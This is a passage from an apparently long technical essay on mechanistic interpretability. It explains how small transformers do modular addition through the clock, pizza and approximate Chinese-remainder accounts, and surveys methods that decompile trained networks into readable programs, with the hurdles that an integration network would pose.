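Multiplying out the square gives the required product, cos wa cos wb. Two of the four heads work this way, one at frequency 35 and one at 52. The other two cancel each other's variation and only make the waves stronger. The MLP computes the products for the remaining frequencies, 14, 41 and 42, which it can do because its nonlinear step, which sets negative numbers to zero, also mixes its inputs.

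The products do appear in the MLP. Nanda and colleagues multiplied the two matrices that come after it into one, which turns neuron activations directly into scores, and found that this matrix reads almost nothing but ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency. Along the cosine direction for frequency 14, the activations were close to

44.6 cos wa cos wb − 43.6 sin wa sin wb.

The identity for cos(w(a + b)) requires two coefficients of equal size and opposite sign. The measurement doesn't force them to match in this way, so their match is strong evidence that the network computes the sum's angle. The other nine directions gave similar results.

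### Replacing parts of the network

Nanda and colleagues then replaced parts of the network with the computations they had attributed to those parts, or deleted what they considered irrelevant. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct answer, so guessing among 113 answers gives a loss of about 4.7.

| Change to the trained network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
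| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with fitted formulas, each using one frequency | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP's output | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the scores | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Delete the ten directions from the MLP's output | 5.27 |

Removing the ten directions makes the network do worse than guessing, while removing everything else makes it do slightly better than before. Together, these results are hard to explain unless the network computes its answers from these waves.

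The sum of cosines still leaves 5% of the variation in the scores unexplained, and 79 neurons do not fit a single-frequency formula well. The improvement also means that the formula omits some noise in the network's real outputs. This hardly matters for a network that makes almost no mistakes, but it would matter for a less accurate one, because explaining its errors would require accounting for the noise.

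Nanda and colleagues also used the key frequencies to look for the rule earlier in training. During the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised the training examples and did not use these frequencies. From epoch 1,400 to 9,400, its test results stayed poor, but deleting the key frequencies increasingly damaged its answers on the training problems because the general rule was gradually replacing memorisation. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, weight decay removed the memorised answers, and test accuracy jumped. A test of the network's answers alone at epoch 9,000 would have found only memorisation, although most of the rule was already in place.

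### The clock and the pizza

This account soon needed revising. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called the procedure above the clock algorithm. They trained similar transformers with modulus 59 and tested what happens when the attention always gives a and b equal weight. In that case, α is zero in the formula for the head, so the square disappears and only the average ½(cos wa + cos wb) remains. These networks still learned modular addition.

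The average of the two points is the point halfway between them, which lies inside the circle. For 5 and 4 with modulus 7, it is (−0.56, −0.70), at 231 degrees. For 1 and 1, which also add up to 2, it lies at 51 degrees, exactly opposite. All pairs with the same answer have their halfway points on one line through the centre, and the region around that line looks like two opposite slices of a pizza. The network has to find the right line and ignore which side of the centre the point is on. Absolute values do this. If the halfway point is (x, y), then

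(|x| − |y|, (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2)

points roughly in the direction of the answer, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. For 5 and 4, this gives (−0.14, 0.79), at 100 degrees, and the nearest number on the circle is 2, at 103 degrees. The trained networks use a more complicated version of this approximation. They never have to multiply two inputs, and the MLP can easily build absolute values from its nonlinear step.

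The pizza algorithm is weak when a and b lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre, where all the slices meet. The score of the correct answer therefore contains an extra factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which is small for such pairs. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the equal-attention network to one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8% overall and to zero at particular values of a − b, as the formula predicts. With three circles it reached 91.4%, because a pair that is opposite on one circle is usually not opposite on the others. A standard transformer reduced to three circles still scored 100%.

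For the equal-attention network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the scores of an isolated circle, and the clock formula explained 75%. As with the probes on the spring network, the clock formula still scored well because the two candidates are closely related. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) found that the clock's waves explain 81% of the variation in artificial scores made purely from the pizza formula, and that the reverse also holds.

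Zhong and colleagues also gradually varied the strength of the attention. Networks with weak attention learned the pizza algorithm, and those with strong attention learned the clock algorithm. The change between them was fairly sharp, though some networks may have used a mixture of the two.

More worryingly, only 34% of the one-layer networks in the same work had embeddings that passed the test for circles, and among networks with two to four layers only 6% to 12% did. The others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study. All these networks had perfect validation accuracy. The test for circles was strict, however. Nanda and colleagues looked for waves in later parts of the network and in the scores, and concluded that every generalising network they had trained with weight decay used some version of the algorithm. But in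 one of them, the formula explained only 64% of the variation in the scores.

### The approximate Chinese remainder theorem

Two years later, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proposed that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one algorithm. They started from the Chinese remainder theorem, which splits a problem with a large modulus into problems with smaller ones. For example, 91 is 7 × 13. Suppose a sum modulo 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on. Below 91, only 10 satisfies both.

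Mathematicians call each of these lists a coset. A prime modulus such as 113 has no factors, so the theorem cannot split it. McCracken and colleagues therefore use approximate cosets. For a frequency k and modulus n, find the step d for which kd leaves remainder 1 when divided by n. An approximate coset around c is

…, c − 2d, c − d, c, c + d, c + 2d, …,

cut off after some number of steps in each direction. At frequency 14 with modulus 113, a step amounts to moving by 8, so this frequency narrows the answer down to c and numbers that differ from it by 8, 16, 24 and so on. Frequency 35 has steps of 42 and leaves a different list. The correct answer is the only number near the centre of every list. The table for modulus 7 shows this on a small scale, because the runners-up are 1 and 3 at frequency 1, 5 and 6 at frequency 2, and 0 and 4 at frequency 3.

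This account also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. McCracken and colleagues prove that if m frequencies are drawn at random and

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1),

then with probability at least ρ the correct answer leads every wrong one by more than δm. For n = 113, with ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, four frequencies are enough. A modulus a hundred times larger needs only eight. The number of frequencies in their trained networks did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

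The researchers first expected the exact theorem to apply to composite moduli. But networks often learned only one frequency that divided the modulus, alongside others that didn't, and the two kinds of neurons behaved alike, so the researchers weakened the theorem until it fitted. That is better practice than looking for a textbook method and reporting it, but it makes the account harder to refute, because an approximate coset is a set of neighbours on one of the circles, and any neuron that computes a wave will be active on one. The logarithmic growth and the preference for exact cosets when the modulus was 66 are more informative evidence.

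Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, went further and claimed that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice". They examined the inputs to the MLP's neurons, before the nonlinear step, in the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both networks, the inputs to a group of neurons with the same frequency formed nearly the same flat disc, the shape that averaging produces.

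The claim seems too strong. They measured what they call a very strong difference between the two types of network in how symmetrically the scores respond to a and b. Zhong and colleagues had used this property to rule out the clock. They also report that some neurons in the networks with learned attention receive products, and they describe attention as a weak source of nonlinearity. The formula for the attention head may explain why both groups found evidence for their view. Its first term is the pizza's average and its second contains the clock's product, so a network with learned attention can have some of each.

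### Which description is the learned concept?

In all three descriptions, the network places both numbers on several circles, finds the direction of their sum on each, and chooses the answer that fits best on all of them. The clock and the pizza are different ways to find the direction, and the Chinese remainder account explains why a few circles are enough. McCracken and colleagues compare this shared rule to a standard search algorithm that programmers can implement with different data structures.

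The one-sentence rule is probably the best candidate for the learned concept. It is readable, works for any modulus, and holds for both clocks and pizzas. It also extends beyond ordinary transformers. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same products of sines and cosines in an image generator that receives pictures of two numbers and draws their sum. But the rule is not detailed enough to predict that a pizza network with one circle will fail on nearly opposite numbers. Anyone who wants to know how a particular network will fail needs the more detailed description, so the right level of detail depends on what the reader wants to do with the rule.

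### The same method on integration

Several things made this success possible, and most of them are missing for Lample and Charton's integration network.

Nanda and colleagues could run the network on every possible input and take the Fourier transform of the complete table. Integration has far too many possible inputs for that, and each answer is a formula rather than a single number. Even a modest extension of modular addition is harder to analyze. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) trained networks to add as many as five numbers and again found waves in them, but says that fully explaining how transformers do it remains difficult.

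Size is an obvious obstacle to doing the same with the integration network, which has 44 million weights, about 200 times the roughly 230,000 implied by the modular addition network's dimensions. Depth may matter more. Because the modular addition network has only one layer, researchers could multiply its last two matrices together and read the scores directly from the neurons. The integration network has twelve layers, each working on what the earlier ones have added.

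The task also helped, because modular addition has the same structure after every number shifts by a constant, which makes waves the natural way to describe it. Integration has regularities too, since a constant factor can be moved outside the integral and a sum can be integrated term by term. But the integration network doesn't follow these rules reliably, as its errors on 17 cos(83x) and x²⁰⁹ + x⁷⁶⁴ show. A description based on the rules would therefore be less accurate for the network than for integration itself.

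Finally, the researchers knew Fourier analysis. Research on modular multiplication shows how much the right tool matters. Earlier studies had found that networks trained on it used nearly all frequencies, which suggested a less readable algorithm than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the wrong choice of waves. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. For example, 5 is 3⁵ and 4 is 3⁴. Multiplying them means adding the exponents to get 9, subtracting 6 because the powers repeat every six steps, and computing 3³, which is 6 modulo 7. Direct multiplication gives the same result, since 5 × 4 = 20, which is also 6 modulo 7. Describing the weights of a network trained with modulus 113 using waves over the exponents, instead of the numbers themselves, made them readable and showed that the network was doing clock addition on the exponents.

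The same could be true of the integration network, but nobody knows what the right coordinates would be. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extends the analysis to group multiplication, where the correct account is in dispute, and notes that Fourier transforms are specific to modular addition. For a narrow family of integrals, the theory behind Risch's algorithm suggests coordinates. If every problem has the form p(x) e^(ix), with p a polynomial of limited degree, the coefficients of p describe it completely, and integration becomes multiplication by a fixed matrix. A small transformer trained only on such problems would be a sensible next target, because researchers could check whether its weights contain that matrix. Finding the matrix would not explain the network that Lample and Charton trained on general formulas. Nanda and colleagues report that even their one-layer network took a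 great deal of manual work, and they expect larger models to require automatic methods.

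## Converting a trained transformer into a readable program

Some automatic methods for extracting rules from small networks produce a runnable program. A program is a convenient form for a recovered rule because it must state every step, and it can be run on new inputs to check whether its answers match the network's.

Some researchers restrict the network before training so that whatever it learns will be easy to write as code. Others train an ordinary transformer and decompile it afterwards, much as a programmer turns machine code back into source code. Restricting the network makes extraction much easier, but only decompiling can be used on a network that already exists, such as Lample and Charton's.

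### From a recurrent network to Python

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated the whole route from a trained network to Python code for an architecture simpler than the transformer. Their method, MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), uses a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one element at a time and keeps a running summary called the hidden state. If xᵢ is the i-th input, hᵢ the hidden state and yᵢ the output, then

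hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ), yᵢ = g(hᵢ).

The network applies the same functions f and g at every step, so it is already structured like a program with a loop. MIPS only has to find formulas for f and g.

MIPS starts by searching for the smallest network that solves the task perfectly, since a small network leaves less to explain. Stretching or rotating the hidden state doesn't change the answers if the weights change to compensate, so training usually ends with an arbitrary and needlessly complicated version. MIPS converts this to a standard form and rounds weights that are within 0.01 of a whole number. Without this simplification, the program extracted for the sum of the last five numbers works, but a person couldn't learn the rule from its five variables and lines such as next_a = −b + c + 190. With it, the five variables hold the last five numbers, and the program adds them up.

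Next, MIPS replaces the continuous hidden states with bits or integers. For the addition of two binary numbers, 10,000 recorded hidden states formed four tight clusters, matching the four possible values of two bits. MIPS tries all 24 ways to label the clusters and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. With four bits, there would be about 20 trillion labellings. Integers appear as points on a regular grid. For example, the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 differ by multiples of 1.5, so MIPS rewrites them as 1.5k + 0.2, with k equal to 1, 2, 4 and 5. The network is now a finite-state machine that look-up tables describe completely, and symbolic regression searches for short formulas that reproduce the tables.

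For binary addition, the result was the method that children learn for long addition. With s and t the two input bits and c a carry bit that starts at 0, each step computes

output = s XOR t XOR c, new c = 1 if s + t + c > 1 and 0 otherwise,

where XOR gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. To add 3 and 1, write them with the lowest digit first, as 1, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 0. The first step outputs 0 and carries 1, the second does the same, and the third outputs 1. The answer is 0, 0, 1, which is 4. Because the rule was now a program, Michaud and colleagues could use a verification tool to prove that it adds any two binary numbers correctly. Testing the network could never have established that.

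Michaud and colleagues tried MIPS on 62 tasks with lists of bits or integers. It solved 32, while GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest model, solved 30. MIPS alone solved 13 tasks, GPT-4 Turbo alone solved 11, and neither solved 19. The comparison was uneven, because GPT-4 Turbo was given one example of an input and its output and had three attempts, while the recurrent networks trained for at least 10,000 steps on batches of 4,096 examples. They wanted only to find out whether MIPS can solve some tasks that a language model cannot, and language models have improved a lot since.

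The figure of 32 out of 62 is more useful as a measure of the extraction itself, because Michaud and colleagues had dropped every task on which the recurrent network fell short of 100% accuracy. When the network solved its task, MIPS recovered a correct program about half the time. It handled addition in base 2 but not in bases 3 to 7, and running sums modulo 3 but not modulo 4 to 8. It also failed on finding the most frequent number in a list, because the networks represented this with continuous values that didn't form clusters. Many of the failures were narrow. In some cases the look-up table had a few wrong entries, and symbolic regression failed to find a formula that a person could still recognize.

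### Transformers with named variables

Transformers lack the loop that a program can copy from a recurrent network. In 2021, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror the parts of a transformer. A "select" operation compares positions and marks which ones each position should attend to. An "aggregate" operation averages the values at the marked positions. Together they represent an attention head, and further operations that act on each position alone represent an MLP. A compiler called Tracr turns RASP programs into transformer weights. Turning trained weights into a RASP program is harder, because they need not correspond to any tidy program.

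In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) designed a transformer that can be converted into a readable program after training. Each variable has its own block of the residual stream, which prevents superposition. Each attention head selects one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value, and writes its result to a new block. In most heads, each position attends to a single other position instead of averaging over many. Each MLP selects two variables and acts as a look-up table. These choices are discrete, but ordinary training makes only small continuous changes, so Friedman and colleagues trained a probability for every option and kept the most probable ones at the end. A fixed procedure then converts the network into a Python program that behaves identically.

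Of seven tasks from the original work on RASP, the programs scored above 99% on five, including sorting and reversing a string. The lowest score was 75.7%, for listing the letters of a string in order of frequency. The inputs were short, at most 16 tokens for the two bracket-matching tasks and 8 for the rest, and the results got worse on longer ones.

The sorting program shows why a faithful, readable program may still not contain a rule. It has about 300 lines, not counting the weights that combine its variables into an answer. One of its attention heads looks for a 1 when filling an early place in the sorted list, and for a 4 when filling a later one. If it finds a 1, it makes a 1 more likely at the start of the answer, which is a sensible hint because small numbers belong near the front. With enough such hints, the program sorts more than 99% of lists of up to eight tokens. The program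 is readable and does exactly what the network does, but it consists of heuristics, so a person who studied all 300 lines would not learn how to sort. By contrast, the sorting program that Weiss and colleagues wrote by hand in RASP needs only two layers with one attention head.

The restrictions don't always reduce accuracy. Friedman and colleagues also trained a restricted network to find names of people, places and organisations in news reports. It scored 76.1 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed names and false alarms, while a standard transformer scored 70.5. Readers can also inspect the program to see reasons for its predictions. For instance, it is more likely to label a word as a place name when the word before it is "at" or "In".

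### The Discrete Transformer

In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) restricted the network even further so they could describe it with formulas instead of look-up tables. In their Discrete Transformer, the residual stream at each position is a list of numbers. Every component picks its inputs from the list, computes one new number and appends it. Nothing overwrites earlier entries, so the list is a complete record of the calculation.

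An attention head can only fetch a number from one position. An MLP consists of several tiny networks, each of which normally takes two numbers and returns one. The final answer is a weighted sum of everything on the list.

The network learns which numbers to pick by starting with a blend of all of them and gradually narrowing it to one. A temperature τ controls the narrowing. If three candidates have scores 2, 1 and 0, their shares of the blend are proportional to exp(score/τ), apart from some random sampling. At the starting temperature of 10, the shares are 37%, 33% and 30%, so training can still compare the candidates. At the final temperature of 0.1, the first candidate's share is more than 99.99%. Zhang and colleagues found that the prediction error fell first and the choices settled slightly later, as the temperature dropped.

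After training, the next step is to identify what each component does. Each head's attention patterns on validation data are checked against two hypotheses, that the head always fetches the value a fixed number of steps back, or that it fetches the largest or smallest of the last few values. Some heads match neither, but on these tasks they were negligible or redundant. For each tiny MLP, symbolic regression searches for a formula, which is fairly easy with only two inputs. The program is then built backwards from the answer by replacing each variable with its formula until only the input remains.

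One of the tasks is to decide whether the last two bits of a sequence differ. If c is the current bit and p the previous one, the extracted code amounts to

v = 3.57 (p − 0.41)(c − 0.41) − 0.61,

answer = −0.56v + 0.17c + 0.17p.

Multiplying this expression out gives about 0.99c + 0.99p − 2.00cp + 0.01. Rounding the coefficients to whole numbers gives c + p − 2cp, which equals 1 when exactly one of the two bits is 1 and 0 otherwise.

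The extracted programs scored 1.00 on 20 of the 24 tasks with whole-number answers. They scored 0.99 on binary addition and 0.98 on balanced brackets, but only 0.67 on dividing a binary number by three and 0.02 on motion in a magnetic field. MIPS, which works on recurrent networks, scored 1.00 on 21 of the same tasks. The Discrete Transformer also handled five tasks with continuous values, such as a damped oscillation and a moving average, to which MIPS does not apply. Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rule their symbolic regression program couldn't express with its basic operations, so the scores measure how well the method recovers rules that those operations can express.

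The restrictions limit what each layer can compute. A head that fetches a single number cannot average over a whole sequence, and a tiny MLP can combine only two numbers at a time. Gathering information from many positions therefore takes many layers, and Zhang and colleagues note that the required depth may grow with input length.

The restrictions also influence which rule the network learns. To find the larger of two successive numbers, the Discrete Transformer normally does arithmetic. When Zhang and colleagues removed its MLPs, it learned an attention head that fetches the larger number instead. In a task about a spring, it normally learned

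yₜ = yₜ₋₁ − yₜ₋₂ + xₜ.

When they hid the last two outputs, it learned

yₜ = −yₜ₋₃ + xₜ + xₜ₋₁.

The second formula follows from the first by substituting the first formula's expression for yₜ₋₁, so both are correct. Zhang and colleagues present this as an advantage, since a scientist may want a rule in a particular form. This is useful for finding a rule that fits the data, but a restricted network trained on the same data can only suggest candidates for what an ordinary transformer has learned.

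### Translating an ordinary transformer exactly

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for ordinary trained transformers of the same type as GPT-2. The method first translates the network into an equivalent program, then removes as much of the program as possible.

The target language is a dialect of RASP called D-RASP (Decompiled RASP). A program begins with two variables, "token" and "pos". At each position, "token" is a list with one entry per vocabulary symbol, with 1 for the symbol that occurs there and 0 for all others. The variable "pos" encodes the position in the same way. Two kinds of operation create new variables. The first, "aggregate", averages an existing variable over the current and earlier positions, using weights set by "select". The second kind acts on each position separately.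 A final operation, "project", turns variables into scores for the next token.

To see how the translation works, take the first layer. The residual stream at position i is the sum E tᵢ + P pᵢ, where tᵢ is the token variable, pᵢ is the position variable, and the matrices E and P hold their learned vectors. An attention head with query matrix Q and key matrix K gives the pair of positions i and j the score

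(E tᵢ + P pᵢ)ᵀ QᵀK (E tⱼ + P pⱼ).

Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. Each term becomes one "select" line. The matrix in the token-with-token line is EᵀQᵀKE, which has one row and one column for every symbol. In a formula, a person could use it to look up how strongly "cos" attends to "x". The product sums over the network's own dimensions, which have no meaning individually, so the size of the program doesn't depend on how wide the residual stream is.

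One component interferes with this. Before each attention layer and each MLP, the network applies layer normalisation, which rescales the vector x to a standard spread:

(x − x̄) / √(σ² + ε) × γ + β.

Here x̄ and σ² are the mean and variance of the entries of x, ε is a tiny constant, and γ and β are learned. The variance depends on the whole vector, so dividing by its square root mixes all the terms that the translation needs to separate. Huang and colleagues replace the division with multiplication by a constant, which leaves (x − x̄)γ′ + β. They prove that the translation is exact if this replacement doesn't change the network's behaviour, but whether it does depends on the network. They cite a 2025 study by Baroni and colleagues, who fine-tuned trained language models to work without the division, with little loss in performance.

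### Why the exact program is so long

An exact translation is usually far too long to read. It has 13 lines for a one-layer network with one head, but each further layer multiplies the number of variables. This is because every head can pass on everything that earlier components produced, and D-RASP keeps a separate variable for every route through the network.

If a network has four heads per layer and each MLP operation is split into operations on single variables, the number of variables grows tenfold per layer. Each head adds a copy of every variable the layer started with, which makes five times as many, and splitting the MLP doubles this. The count goes from 2 to 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000 over four layers. Each head also needs a "select" line for every pair of existing variables, which comes to 4 × 2,000², or 16 million lines, in the fourth layer. The complete program for a four-layer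 network has 16,201,616 lines, compared with 56 for a one-layer network.

Huang and colleagues shorten the program by removing parts and checking whether the answers change. Every connection in the network gets a gate θ between 0 (removed) and 1 (kept), and an automatic procedure adjusts the gates to minimise

(difference from the original network's outputs) + λ × (sum of all θ).

The difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. A higher λ produces a shorter but less accurate program. When the procedure removes a connection, it substitutes a constant chosen to minimize the disruption caused by the missing input.

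The procedure never writes out all 16 million lines. It starts with connections between whole components, where cutting one removes every route through it, then examines the individual routes that survive, and finally the individual pairs in the "select" lines. For each network, the researchers try many values of λ and keep the shortest program that matches the network's answers on at least 90% of inputs. If an answer has several tokens, all of them must match.

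The remaining program still contains tables of learned numbers. The method tries to replace these with primitives, which are simple operations from a library, and keeps a replacement only if the answers still match. One primitive selects positions with the same token, another selects the preceding position, and a third keeps only the largest entry of a list. In the published programs, primitives replaced 34% of the "select" operations, 30% of the "project" operations and 19% of the MLP operations. People have to interpret the rest from the tables, which is possible only because the rows and columns stand for symbols or positions.

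### Three lines for the most frequent character

One of the four-layer networks had learned to find the most frequent character in a string. Pruning cut its program from 16,201,616 lines to three:

1. Average the token variable over all positions.
2. Use the averages as the scores for the answer.
3. Turn the scores into probabilities.

For the string "b a b c b", the averages are 0.2 for a, 0.6 for b and 0.2 for c, if we ignore the special tokens that mark its start and end. The highest score belongs to b, which is correct. A one-layer network trained on the same task gave an equivalent program. This is a rule in the full sense, because it can be stated in one sentence and works for strings of any length.

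A network that had learned to copy a list of different numbers needed a slightly longer program. The program first records which token comes before each position. To continue the copy, it then finds the position whose preceding token matches the current one and outputs the token there. If the list is 14, 23, 6, 9 and the network has just written 23, the program outputs 6, because 6 follows 23 in the original list. Interpretability researchers had already found attention heads in language models that do this, called induction heads, but Huang and colleagues obtained the mechanism automatically.

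The sorting program also works one number at a time. Given 10, 15, 4 and 9, it starts with the smallest number, 4. A "select" table then gives the most weight to numbers slightly larger than the last one written, so after 9 it picks 10. After 15, no larger number remains, so the attention spreads over many positions, and an MLP operation responds by producing the token that ends the list. This program is much closer to a rule than the 300 lines of hints that Friedman and colleagues extracted. But its task was also easier, because no number appeared twice and the network could build on what it had already written, whereas Friedman and colleagues' network had to fill every place in the list at once.

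A program for brackets shows how averages can be used for counting. The network reads strings of opening brackets a and closing brackets b, nested at most four deep, and must predict which symbols can come next. Averages give proportions rather than counts, but every string begins with exactly one start token, so that token's share represents a count of one. After "a a b", the four tokens so far have shares of 1/4 for the start token, 1/2 for a and 1/4 for b. The share of a exceeds that of b by 1/4, or one unit, so one bracket is open. The program allows another a if the excess is below four units, b if it is above zero, and the end of the string if it is zero, so in this case it allows a and b but not the end.

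### When decompilation works

Huang and colleagues trained networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. A network that still gives correct answers on the longer inputs shows length generalization. Theorists had conjectured that transformers generalize this way on tasks that a short RASP program can solve. If the conjecture holds because the networks learn such programs, the networks that generalize should also be the ones that can be decompiled.

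The method worked only on tasks where some network generalized to longer inputs, though not on all of them. On eight of eleven algorithmic tasks, some network generalized, and the method decompiled a network for each. On the other three, which were parity (whether a string has an odd number of 1s), binary addition, and copying strings with repeated symbols, no network generalized and none could be decompiled. Huang and colleagues also trained networks on 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. Networks for 14 of these generalized, and the method decompiled networks for 9 of the 14 and for none of the other three.

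These figures describe only the network that generalized best on each task, out of many trained with different combinations of depth, width and other settings. A second experiment gives a better idea of how an ordinary training run would turn out. It used ten networks for each of the eight algorithmic tasks, all trained with the same settings but different random starting weights.

| Task | Generalized to longer inputs | Decompiled | Different programs found |
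|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent character | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Majority of 0s or 1s | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Three interleaved majorities | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Counting from one number to another | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Copying, no repeated token | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Copying, no repeated pair of tokens | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Copying in reverse | 8 | 9 | 4 |

On the most-frequent-character task, all ten networks yielded the same program, even though pruning left them with seven different patterns of connections. This is reassuring because a learned rule shouldn't depend on the random starting weights. But generalizing and decompiling don't always go together. Two networks trained on interleaved majorities yielded programs but didn't generalize, and three that copied strings correctly at every length didn't yield programs.

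The conversion also worked on tasks that transformers do easily. Attention computes averages, so a program that finds the most frequent character takes only three lines. MIPS failed on the comparable task because recurrent networks keep such counts as continuous values. But MIPS recovered exact programs for running parity and binary addition, which need only one bit of memory that changes at each step, while the transformers failed to learn either task in a way that carried over to longer inputs. The versions of the tasks differed, so this is not a controlled comparison. Still, a rule that a person can express briefly may take a long program to express in a particular network, and the network may then learn something else.

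### What a failed decompilation means

Huang and colleagues argue that when a network doesn't generalize, failure to decompile it is a finding about the network, not a flaw in the method. The network may rely on heuristics, in which case there is no short program to recover.

They have some good evidence for this. When they kept layer normalisation and only tried to remove connections, most of the networks that had failed still needed a large share of their connections. They also tested whether these networks follow a clean rule at the lengths used in training and fail to decompile only because they behave erratically on longer inputs. They took six networks that were almost perfect on short inputs but poor on long ones, and looked for a program that matched each network on short inputs only. Three of the six could now be decompiled. For the other three, replacing layer normalisation still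 made nearly every answer wrong. So even when a network behaves correctly over a limited range, this method may not find a program for that range.

It is harder to rule out that the method missed a short program for the networks that did generalize. Huang and colleagues concede that this can happen, though they say uncommonly, when a network depends on the division in layer normalisation. It doesn't look uncommon on the formal languages, where five of the 14 networks that generalized could not be decompiled, and all five needed the division.

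The bracket languages are the most awkward case. The method decompiled networks for brackets nested up to 2, 4 and 12 deep, but failed on the network for depth 3, although that network had only one layer with one head and made no errors on the tests. A short program for depth 3 exists, because changing the 4 to a 3 in the depth 4 program would produce one. The depth 3 network may compute its answers in some other way, or it may follow much the same rule but use the division, which the translation removes, as one of its steps. In the second case, a translation that kept the division might give a short program.

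Another of the five failures was expected. No program was found for the language of strings of 0s, 1s and 2s in which the last symbol other than 2 must be a 0, and theoretical work had already shown that C-RASP, a closely related dialect, cannot express this language.

A successful decompilation is much more informative than a failed one because it produces a program that anyone can test, even if a 90% match leaves up to one input in ten unexplained. A failed decompilation shows only that one search, in one language and with one simplification of the network, found no program short enough. For example, MIPS found no program for 30 of its 62 recurrent networks, although all 62 had solved their tasks perfectly.

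### What integration would require

Lample and Charton's network would be much harder to convert. Its encoder and decoder each have six layers, with eight heads per layer. With eight heads, the number of variables grows by a factor of 18 per layer instead of 10. By Huang and colleagues' formula, a single six-layer stack would give a program of about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ lines before pruning. Pruning in stages avoids writing out all these lines, but the few that matter still have to be found. The formula also omits the decoder's attention to the encoder, which GPT-2 lacks and which the translation would have to be extended to cover.

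The input format is another difficulty, because a mathematical formula is a tree and prefix notation flattens it into a sequence. In + × x sin x cos x, the program has to work out that the first term of the sum is × x sin x. It can do this by counting how many expressions are still missing. The count starts at one, × raises it to two, x lowers it to one, sin leaves it at one because it needs an argument itself, and the next x lowers it to zero, so the term is complete. This is similar to counting brackets, which D-RASP can do. But the program would have to repeat the count for every operator in the formula and then compare whole expressions. To recognise y′ next to a function of y, for instance, it has to check that one part of the formula is the derivative of another, however long y is.

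D-RASP has no convenient way to store an expression of variable length. One of the copying networks used a variable with an entry for every possible sequence of three tokens. With a vocabulary of 50 symbols, such a variable has 125,000 entries, and one for sequences of seven tokens would have almost 800 billion. A program for integration would need a more compact representation of expressions, and nobody knows what representation the network uses.

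The library of primitives would also have to grow. "Same token" and "previous position" are enough to describe copying, but integration would need operations such as "differentiate this factor" or "divide these two coefficients". Mathematicians could supply a list, probably made up of the steps in a calculus textbook, but the method would then have no primitives for expressing an unfamiliar rule. Testing each replacement against the network's answers offers some protection against wrongly attributing the textbook rule to the network. But if the network follows an unfamiliar procedure, the resulting program would be full of unexplained tables.

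The link with length generalization is another reason for doubt, because the integration network fails on some simple problems that differ from its training examples. If networks that fail outside their training range tend not to contain short programs, this one is a poor candidate for conversion. A small transformer trained only on integrals of the form p(x) e^(ix) would again be a better first target, if it generalizes to polynomials of higher degree than those in its training data.

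Huang and colleagues think a short program is unlikely to describe a whole language model, because the text the model learns from is so varied. But a language model may contain short programs for individual tasks, and they cite induction heads, which work like their program for copying, as a reason to look for more.

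## Why extraction falls short in large language models: the case of arithmetic

If language models contain short programs for individual tasks, addition is a good place to look for one. The rule is well known, and the models usually get small sums right, although they learned arithmetic only as a by-product of predicting text. Since 2024, several groups have traced how these models add and found recognisable pieces of arithmetic, but the groups disagree about whether the pieces form a rule.

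### A transformer that only adds

A network trained only on addition shows what a full answer would look like. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer on 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible sums of two five-digit numbers. The network outputs the digits of the sum from left to right, so it can't use the school method, which starts with the units. Before it outputs each digit, it has to compute whether the digits to the right will produce a carry.

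Quirke and Barez found that the network computes each digit separately. For the thousands digit, one attention head adds the two thousands digits and ignores carries. A second head determines whether the hundreds digits add up to less than 9, exactly 9, or more. A third determines whether the tens digits produce a carry. These three results have 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 possible combinations, and the MLP turns each combination into a digit.

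This procedure works for 45 + 55. The tens digits add up to 9, so the carry from the units passes through them and makes the hundreds digit 1 instead of 0. The procedure should fail for 445 + 555, where the tens digits and the hundreds digits both add up to 9. The thousands digit then depends on the carry from the units, but the network doesn't use the units digits to compute it, so the procedure gives 0 instead of 1. Quirke and Barez predicted that such chains of carries would cause errors, and tests confirmed it.

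Quirke and Barez also replaced each head's output with its average. Doing this to the head that adds the digits raised the loss on sums without carries from 0.05 to 3.7, while doing it to either of the other heads raised the loss only to 0.08. The account is incomplete because they did not verify the table of 60 combinations or work out the slightly different method for the first two digits, but a person could still follow the rule and would make the same mistakes as the network.

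### Thousands of heuristics

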